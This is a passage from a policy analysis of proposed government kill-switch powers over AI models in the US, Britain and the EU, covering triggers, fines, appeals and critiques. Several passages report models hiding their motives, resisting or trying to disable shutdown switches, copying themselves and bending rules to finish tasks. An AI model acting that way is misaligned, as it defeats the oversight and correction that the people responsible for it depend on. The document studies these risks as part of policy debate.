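To get an independent review, the developer would have to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, in this case by 17 May. The draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for an order. Both omissions could harm a developer that had already fixed the problem.

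The public might learn little about the incident itself. The draft exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The exemption gives companies less reason to withhold embarrassing details from the department, but outside researchers would have less opportunity to learn from a failure.

### An order requires an incident, not just a risk

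The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Supporters often describe a wider power. Lieu writes of ordering a slowdown or shutdown of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. In the draft, evidence of a "credible risk" appears only in the description of the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take, and such a risk would not be enough for an emergency order.

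In the June episode, the government was worried about what people might do with a model whose safeguards researchers had bypassed. Roll Call reports no death, damage or disobedience by the model, so the Secretary probably could not have issued an order under the bill, and officials who wanted to act would have had to use export law again. Lieu's office nevertheless says that the bill addresses the problems behind both that case and the Hugging Face breach.

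There is a reasonable argument for requiring an incident. A shutdown affects every customer, and a government that needed only a forecast could order one on weak or political grounds. A court can also examine a past event more easily than a forecast. The requirement is also a relatively small obstacle when a model misbehaves by itself, because hiding its actions or resisting a shutdown would already count as an incident.

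Waiting for a covered incident is more dangerous when people misuse a model. A model that helps someone plan an attack may not hide anything from its developer or resist instructions, so the first covered incident might be the attack itself. A shutdown could then prevent only later attacks. For this kind of danger, the bill mostly relies on the developer to use its switch voluntarily.

### What the fines would mean to a developer

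A covered company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a switch or report an incident, and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

These penalties are severe for a company that only just met the revenue condition. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times the company's daily revenue. After defying the order for 25 days, it would owe a full year's revenue.

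The maximum fine of $20 million a day is a weaker deterrent for developers with more revenue. A developer with revenue of $7.3 billion a year takes in $20 million a day, and the largest developers probably take in much more. One with $36.5 billion a year would take in $100 million a day. If all of that came from a single model, obeying an order to shut it down would cost the developer $100 million a day in revenue, while refusing would cost at most $20 million a day in fines.

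| Yearly revenue from the technology | Revenue per day | Maximum fine for defying an order, as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $36.5 billion | $100 million | 20% |

A large developer might still obey an order. The Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to step in, and ignoring a court is much more dangerous than paying a fine. A developer that openly kept a dangerous model running would also risk losing customers. These pressures would probably matter more to the biggest companies than the fines, but they would take time. The fines would too, because the Secretary could impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

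A provision on technical defects could weaken the penalties further. The draft would not count a violation caused by a defect if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty report, but the provision also appears to cover a switch that fails when the government orders a shutdown. Since the draft does not require tests, an emergency might be the first time anyone discovered that the switch didn't work.

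### How the FRONTIER Act differs

On the same day, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced another bipartisan House bill with a power to stop AI models, together with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act.

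The FRONTIER Act would create a general system of oversight that includes the emergency power. It covers developers based on how much they spend on AI research and development, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents as a way to spare smaller companies. Their duties would depend on their size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, these include publishing model cards (documents describing a model and its limits) and having a plan for managing risks. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents and accept independent evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act imposes no comparable duties before anything goes wrong, apart from maintaining the switch.

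According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the government would have to base an emergency order on an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to wait for an incident. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no hearing on the order itself, only a petition that the Secretary can refuse by not answering.

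| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| First challenge | Petition to the Secretary, who may refuse by silence | Fast hearing, where the government must justify the order |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal district court in Washington, D.C., then the appeals court |
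| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Criminal penalties | None | For wilful violations |
| State laws on AI safety | Not affected | No new state duties in the areas the bill covers |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government wider power to act early but make it defend its decision sooner. This combination seems better for a case like the one in June, when officials feared what might happen and the developer had good reason to want a quick hearing. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would apparently rule out another improvised export order on those grounds.

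The two powers might be able to coexist, with one covering imminent risks and the other covering incidents that have already occurred. But many emergencies would involve both, so if Congress passed both bills, it would need to decide which procedure applied.

The main political disagreement is over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating substantive new duties for AI developers on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts federal rules displacing state ones but would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond the federal standard. Trahan moved towards that position on 19 November with an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal standard, but no revised bill text had followed a week later. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

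### The bill's prospects in December 2026

At the end of November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that the bill was a common-sense idea and that the session was long enough to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress starts, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

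Congress looks unlikely to pass such a law in that time. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the election and had warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The Associated Press asked members of Congress about AI bills that week and found that neither party expected any to advance. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, explaining why: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

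A similar idea had already failed in the Senate. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. He asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Because one objection was enough, the bill's failure does not show how a majority of senators would have voted.

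Lieu will have more influence in January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest position in the House, and they will control the House in the new Congress. Solender reports that Lieu has also privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to the party's leaders. A new version of the bill would therefore have a better chance of reaching a House vote in 2027. To become law, it would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto.

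## The British and European case: powers over data centres and over the market

The American bill would send the government's order to the developer of a model. In Britain, a group of MPs and members of the House of Lords proposed sending it to the data centre where the model runs. The European Union already has the power to make a developer take a model off the European market.

A British order could stop copies of a model that no developer controls, but it would have no effect on a model running abroad. The European power applies to foreign developers, though regulators would probably need weeks or months to use it.

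### Sobel's last-resort powers

Alex Sobel (2026), a Labour and Co-operative MP, set out the British proposal in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services such as energy, health and transport. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12): seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

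ControlAI, the campaign group that also endorsed the American bill, says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel to propose the amendment. The group points out that NC12 could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition would have little practical effect, because the shutdown power does not depend on it and the term appears only in a list of dangers that the government would have to report on to Parliament every six months.

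NC12 would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. The switch would not have existed until those regulations were made. The government has said that Parliament would have to approve most regulations under the bill, usually after a consultation, so a working switch would probably have come months after the law.

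The minister could use the powers only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer network or system that the bill protects, such as an electricity company's.
- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. This means that it is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

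In some cases, this test would let a minister act earlier than the American AI Kill Switch Act would allow. Suppose criminals used a popular model running in London to break into the control network of one electricity company. The minister could act before a blackout, because the break-in would count as the compromise and the possible blackout as the risk. NC12 also clearly covers deliberate misuse, while it is uncertain whether the American draft does.

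But NC12 counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. If the criminals ran their own copy of an open-weight model on rented servers, NC12 would arguably not cover it.

A developer's unreleased model would not qualify either. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, saying the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. That is doubtful, because the developer could keep the model private until it was finished, and the minister might have no compromise to point to.

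### Drills, enforcement and the High Court

Under NC12, the regulations would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI systems to have the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the minister's order. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises. This last requirement is an improvement on the American draft, which does not require developers to test their switches.

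After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before it could reopen.

An operator that failed to carry out these duties would commit an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or might be about to, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. The American bill relies on fines and court action to overcome a refusal, which would take longer.

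Officials who stepped in like this would have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and explain its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation.

Under NC12, however, this right applies to the enforcement powers, not to the original shutdown direction. If an operator refused to comply and officials closed its building, it would have an explicit right to go to the High Court, while an operator that obeyed immediately might have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a government decision. A better draft would give both operators the same right.

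The minister would also have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days on the direction and the reasons for it, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.

### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 and many other amendments on 16 June 2026. Sobel said that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market, and argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

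The Commons passed the bill that day without a formal vote and sent it to the Lords with Sobel's clause left out. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs first voted down other amendments, including one for a register of threatening foreign powers, by 258 votes to 151.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that he called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system.

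Their version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would extend the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. The minister could then send an order to the company behind a model as well as to the data centre. Anyone who broke the rules could go to prison for up to two years.

The new version also partly closes the gap for private systems. It covers a compromise caused by any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include the criminals' own copy on rented servers. But the minister could still order an individual AI system to be shut down only if it was widely used or served essential services. To stop the private copy, the minister would have to order the data centre to be shut down.

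The redraft also introduced a mistake, which Parliament could easily fix. Its sponsors added a paragraph on penalties without updating the references to later paragraphs, so the High Court provision refers to the wrong paragraph.

The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access there would not stop people from developing or misusing models elsewhere. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), concluded that this opposition made the proposal unlikely to become law.

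The Cabinet Office is right about models that run abroad, but its answer is much weaker when the AI system attacking British networks is in a British data centre. Switching off that system could end the attack, even if copies kept running in other countries.

### The powers the government prefers

The government's own bill already contains emergency powers. In July a minister told the Lords that it would let the government direct regulators and regulated companies when a cyber incident threatened national security. Westminster Brief's record of the debate gives the example of ordering an organisation to remove an intruder from its network. The minister called these powers "last-resort levers", nearly the same term Sobel used for his.

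Data centres above a certain size count as essential services under the bill, so a minister might be able to use one of these directions to have an AI system switched off. The main gap is that the directions do not come with NC12's duties to install shutdown equipment, set up a secure channel and hold drills, so an operator might have to work out how to obey during the emergency.

Parliament might also learn less about a direction than it would under NC12. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would be able to scrutinise directions the government had redacted for security reasons. The minister said yes, but Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) shows Spencer raising the point again two weeks later.

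In the Lords, the government proposed a further power that could work as a kill switch for AI in essential services. A minister could order a company to stop using, remove or disable a product that created a risk to national security, wherever in the world its supplier was. If an electricity company depended on an American model that created such a risk, the minister could order the company to stop using it, even if the model ran in Virginia.

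This would partly answer the Cabinet Office's objection to a kill switch. But everyone else could keep using the model, and attackers could still use it against Britain. The power would also be fairly slow, since the minister would have to give the company a reasonable period to comply. The minister would have to consult the company and the supplier first, unless this was impracticable or would harm national security.

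Ministers were also considering wider controls. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

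Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised a government clause tabled that month as far too broad. Smith wrote that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused, and that Parliament would have little time to examine it.

The bill was not yet law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The article's summary of the bill covers incident reports and warnings to customers, but mentions no power to shut down AI systems.

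### What closing a data centre would stop

An order to a data centre does not require the developer's cooperation, or even a developer in control of the model. This matters most for open-weight models and stolen copies. The table compares an order to the developer with the closure of a British data centre under Clement-Jones's version.

| Where the model runs | Order to the developer | Closure of a British data centre |
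|---|---|---|
| A hosted model with copies in Britain and abroad | Stops every copy the developer controls | Stops only the copies in that building |
| A hosted model that runs only abroad | Works if the developer obeys | No effect |
| An open-weight model on rented servers in Britain | No effect | Stops that copy |
| A stolen copy in a British data centre | No effect | Stops it, if officials know where it is |
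| An open-weight model on an office server | No effect | Probably none, because the site is too small |

The effect on a hosted model could be brief, because the developer's servers in another country might take over. To stop the model completely, the minister would also need the developer's help.

The bill uses capacity to define which data centres it regulates. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that separate rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that supply essential services. Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator add smaller data centres if an incident there could seriously affect the country, but neither measure would cover a single server in an office.

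Closing a data centre would do the most harm to its other users. In the July debate, the government minister said data centres support everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. If an insurer kept its policy records in the same building as a dangerous model, its claims desk would close even if it had never used the model. Enough losses like this could amount to the large-scale disruption of essential services that the power is meant to prevent.

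A minister could try to avoid this by ordering a shutdown of the AI system alone. Whether that would work depends on who runs the servers. A cloud company that owns them can usually stop one customer's machines. Other operators rent out space and electricity to tenants who bring their own servers, and may not know what the tenants are running. They could cut the power to one tenant's equipment, but officials would first have to identify the right tenant. The drills in NC12 would be a good way to find such problems before an emergency.

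### Britain's dependence on foreign technology

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but told ITPro that they would solve only half the problem. He argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, made a similar argument in the June debate. She said Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, citing the competition regulator. She also cited that month's American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. Smith adds that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models.

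Boost and Onwurah are right that another government could cut off services that Britain needs. But this is a different problem from Britain's inability to stop a dangerous model in another country. Buying from British suppliers, as Boost recommends, would make Britain less vulnerable to a foreign shutdown and would benefit Civo, but it would not stop a model in Virginia from attacking a British hospital.

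A British minister's power could also cover foreign-owned data centres, since an American company's building in London is still subject to British law. But if most public services rely on two companies, using the power to close one of their sites could do a lot of damage, and customers would have few other places to go.

Miotti, by contrast, argues that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its own borders. This is a good reason to have the power, even though it would cover only some of the threats Britain faces.

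### The EU's power to take a model off the market

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots and coding agents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

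The Commission's AI Office would usually begin a case by asking the developer for information. An independent scientific panel can also alert the office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU.

The office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so if the developer's answers are not enough, or if it is investigating a possible large-scale danger from one of the most advanced models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who can offer safety commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

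The developer has a right to respond before the Commission takes a measure. Article 94 applies the EU's general rules on unsafe or unlawful products, which give a company at least 10 working days to reply unless the case is too urgent. If the Commission proposed a withdrawal on Monday 7 December, the developer would normally have until at least 21 December.

In a clear emergency, the Commission could in theory act within days. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk, but does not expressly require one before a withdrawal. However, the Commission would have to show that a withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard without testing the model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. A case with a full evaluation would more likely take weeks or months.

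The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion, that is about $1.1 billion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same company would have to defy an order for 55 days before its fines reached that amount. The European fine is therefore a stronger deterrent for the largest developers, but before imposing it, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's AI Act does not let officials turn off a developer's servers in the meantime, whereas NC12 would in Britain.

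A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market. If the Commission withdrew the model behind the insurer's coding agent, the insurer's Paris office would lose the agent while its London office kept it. The developer could keep serving customers outside the EU, arguably even from servers in Finland. A hacker outside the EU could still use the model against a French hospital, and a withdrawal would not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model from running.

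For these reasons, the power works better against a developer that keeps selling a model without properly controlling its risks than against an attack in progress. The danger from such a developer may last for months, so the Commission has time to test the model and hear the developer's side, which makes it less likely to withdraw a safe product by mistake.

Rules of this kind may also affect developers long before a regulator withdraws anything. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for the delays, but Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so other laws or business reasons must explain the delays there and probably some of those in the EU.

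## The case against a government switch, and the case that it is too little

Some critics of the proposals don't trust officials with a shutdown power, at least on the terms in the AI Kill Switch Act. Others would give officials the power but expect it to come too late to prevent the worst outcomes.

The objections about abuse and unfair procedure are serious, but Congress could meet most of them by rewriting the bill. To meet the objection about timing, it would instead need controls on building AI, which would give the government much more power than a switch would.

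### The fear of political misuse

People who worry about abuse point to the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and within hours Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, called the effect "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The models stayed offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

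The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in rival models. No independent body settled the question before the models went offline. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order.

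Critics also had reasons to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who saw that earlier threat as an attack on private property, because the government reserves the label for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a company in a dispute with the administration would have good reason to fear one. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, saw export controls as a way to rein in AI developers.

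Lieu draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Under his bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the developer challenged it. The Commerce Department's letter had no comparable standards. Some critics of the June order want a law for this reason. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government is going to switch models on and off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which supports AI oversight, objects that export control was the "least answerable instrument" available.

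But the bill would leave export law as it is, so an official with a grudge could still use whichever power had fewer conditions. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because it would make its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks. Lieu and Moran could add a similar clause and require the Secretary to publish the reasons for an order within a few days.

Kennedy's Senate bill left the decision to use the switch with the companies, The Express Tribune reported. This would protect developers from vindictive officials, but the public would depend on a company's willingness to give up revenue, something Anthropic was unwilling to do in June, if Sacks's account is right.

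### Triggers that could fit almost any developer

Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of prescriptions. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes him calling it "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

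The AI Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude a doctor's practice, which largely answers Paul's point about coverage. The Act is more open to criticism on when the government may act. Klaassen and Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

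The vaguest trigger is a model's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, because the draft does not require any harm to result. Agents often bend small rules to finish a task, so a Secretary who looked hard enough could probably find a covered incident at every large developer. The Secretary could then order one company to act and ignore the same behaviour at its rivals. The broad definition therefore makes political misuse easier, even if every order is technically lawful.

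Supporters can reply that a trivial incident could not justify a shutdown, because an order must be proportionate. If an agent changed one settings file, the Secretary might reasonably order the developer to suspend one account, but a court would probably reject an order to stop the model worldwide. Supporters can also argue that the lack of a harm threshold lets the government act before anyone dies.

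Both points are sound, but they don't require such a loose definition. Congress could keep concealment and resistance to shutdown as triggers on their own, and count an unintended goal as an incident only if it posed a serious threat of harm.

Rasser's article, published on the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, argues for options between doing nothing and a full shutdown. The June episode supports this. Tech Policy Press reported that after two weeks the Commerce Department let Anthropic share Mythos with a list of organisations and with its own foreign employees. The department might have caused much less disruption if it had allowed this from the start. The bill allows measures this narrow but does not require them.

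### Orders that take effect before a court hears them

A developer would have to obey an emergency order while appealing it, and the first appeal would go to the official who issued the order. The draft bill would give the company a chance at a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown, which could cost it far more. Only the developer could challenge the order, so a hospital that relied on the model could not appeal under the bill.

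American law sometimes lets the government act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court held that officials could immediately stop work at a mine that endangered the public, as long as a prompt hearing followed. Supporters of the AI bill could fairly say that a model attacking a power grid is at least as urgent as an unsafe mine.

But the mining law gave owners more protection than the AI draft would give developers. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. An order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing. The AI draft does not guarantee developers an answer to such a request or an end date for an order.

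The federal appeals court might be a better safeguard than the draft's wording suggests. Appeals courts can normally pause an agency's order while they review it, and nothing in the draft prevents this, so a developer with a strong case might get its model back online within days. But the developer would have to persuade judges to overrule a security decision quickly, perhaps on classified evidence. An expiry date on the order would help more, because the government would then have to justify keeping the model offline.

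The June order was also open to challenge in court, and its legal basis was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is doubtful that access to a model counts as a release of controlled technology, even if a user could laboriously copy the model's abilities from its answers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government clear authority, which would make orders more predictable but remove one argument a developer could use against a bad order.

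### The "internet kill switch" dispute

Congress had a similar argument about the internet in 2010. In June that year, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the President declare a cyber emergency, during which a new office in the Department of Homeland Security could order operators of critical networks to take protective measures.

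Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". About two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the sponsors asking for changes to protect free speech and privacy. Lieberman hurt his case when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability.

The sponsors replied that the President already had a broader power. A 1934 communications law allows the President to take over or close communications facilities in wartime. The new bill would have been more precise, because emergency measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would expire after 30 days unless the President renewed them. Lieu now argues similarly that rules written for AI emergencies would be better than improvised export controls.

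In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, which gave the American critics a vivid example. The following month, the sponsors introduced a new version that said no federal official could shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version, and businesses' dislike of new security rules was probably part of the reason.

The comparison is imperfect because people could still publish, organise and use other models if the government shut down one AI model, whereas an internet shutdown would stop almost all online speech. But the 2010 bill had an expiry date and a duty to choose the least disruptive measure. The AI draft lacks both limits, though Lieu and Moran could add them. They also call their own bill a "kill switch", a label that Lieberman and Collins spent months trying to remove from theirs.

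### A push towards open-weight and foreign models

Customers may also respond to a shutdown power by choosing models that the American government can't stop. CEPA, a policy institute that works on US-European relations, says the June order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) adds that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable abilities remained available elsewhere.

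If the insurer's Paris office had lost its coding agents for 18 days because of a letter from Washington, its managers might well have switched to an open-weight model on their own servers. The more customers did this, the less an order to an American developer could achieve. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

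Rep. Ted Lieu's best reply is his claim, in an August CNBC interview that his office republished, that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies. A law that covers only these models would therefore still address a present danger. Beall, whose group endorsed the bill, expects the opposite incentive. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Beall compares a shutdown capability to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast.

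Customers may trust a model more if its developer can shut it down, but less if a government can do so without warning. Most would probably keep the hosted model and add an open-weight one as a backup, since running their own model costs money and may mean accepting weaker performance. They would have more reason to abandon the hosted model completely if the government used its power often or without explanation. A careful procedure would therefore keep the switch useful as well as protect developers' rights.

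### Why a stop after an incident may come too late

ControlAI supports the shutdown powers in both countries but sees them as a first step. Its larger aim is to prevent companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

A switch works only if someone notices the problem and decides to act, and the switch still functions. A capable model could interfere with all three. Semafor reported in July that models had already been caught hiding their motives, trying to disable a switch and trying to copy themselves across the internet. People have recovered from the failures so far, but they might not recover from the failure of a much stronger system that could resist being shut down. A shutdown power that can be used only after an incident would then be useless.

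The American draft makes this worse by excluding events in structured testing. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a new model would hide its actions and disable its monitoring software. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order on that evidence, even if the developer planned to release the model the next day. The exclusion exists because developers need to be able to test dangerous behaviour without triggering a shutdown, but tests are also where people are most likely to find a problem before it does any harm.

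Supporters can reply that a switch does not rule out earlier controls, and that Congress should not leave current models without one while it debates how to handle future models. That is a good argument for passing a switch, but it does not show that a switch would be enough.

### Banning superintelligence

The most sweeping American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI before anyone has built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

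Unlike a kill switch, which applies to systems already running, the bill would control what companies may build. One practical advantage of acting earlier is that regulators have a fair chance of finding out about training in advance, because training a leading model takes large data centres and a great deal of electricity. Once training ends, the model is a file that someone could copy or steal.

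Such a ban is hard to write precisely. *Reason* magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. A list of precursor traits invites this problem because the abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as programming, are often the ones customers pay for. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That would target one dangerous process, but lawmakers would still have to specify how much AI help a human researcher may accept.

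### Amodei's outline for government control of training

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls on development but opposes a general pause. In an essay two days before the June order, he called for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* summarises the list). He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release if the testers found unacceptable risks.

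By November, Amodei was asking for government power at an earlier stage. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

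The wait would give people time to find a hidden fault before the model could pass it on. Amodei's plan would also let officials act on a risk assessment or a test result without an incident, and it could cover a model that had no customers yet. The main gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act are that it lacks these provisions.

Parts of the idea are not new. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to join a government evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can set limits on AI development that inspectors and independent auditors can verify. If this is right, the government would not have to take a developer's word that it had kept to the rules.

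### What controls on building would cost

A kill switch does fairly little harm until someone uses it, but a waiting period delays every much stronger model and its benefits, even when the model is safe. Regulators would also need enough experts to judge a training plan before the model exists, which is harder than judging what a finished model has done.

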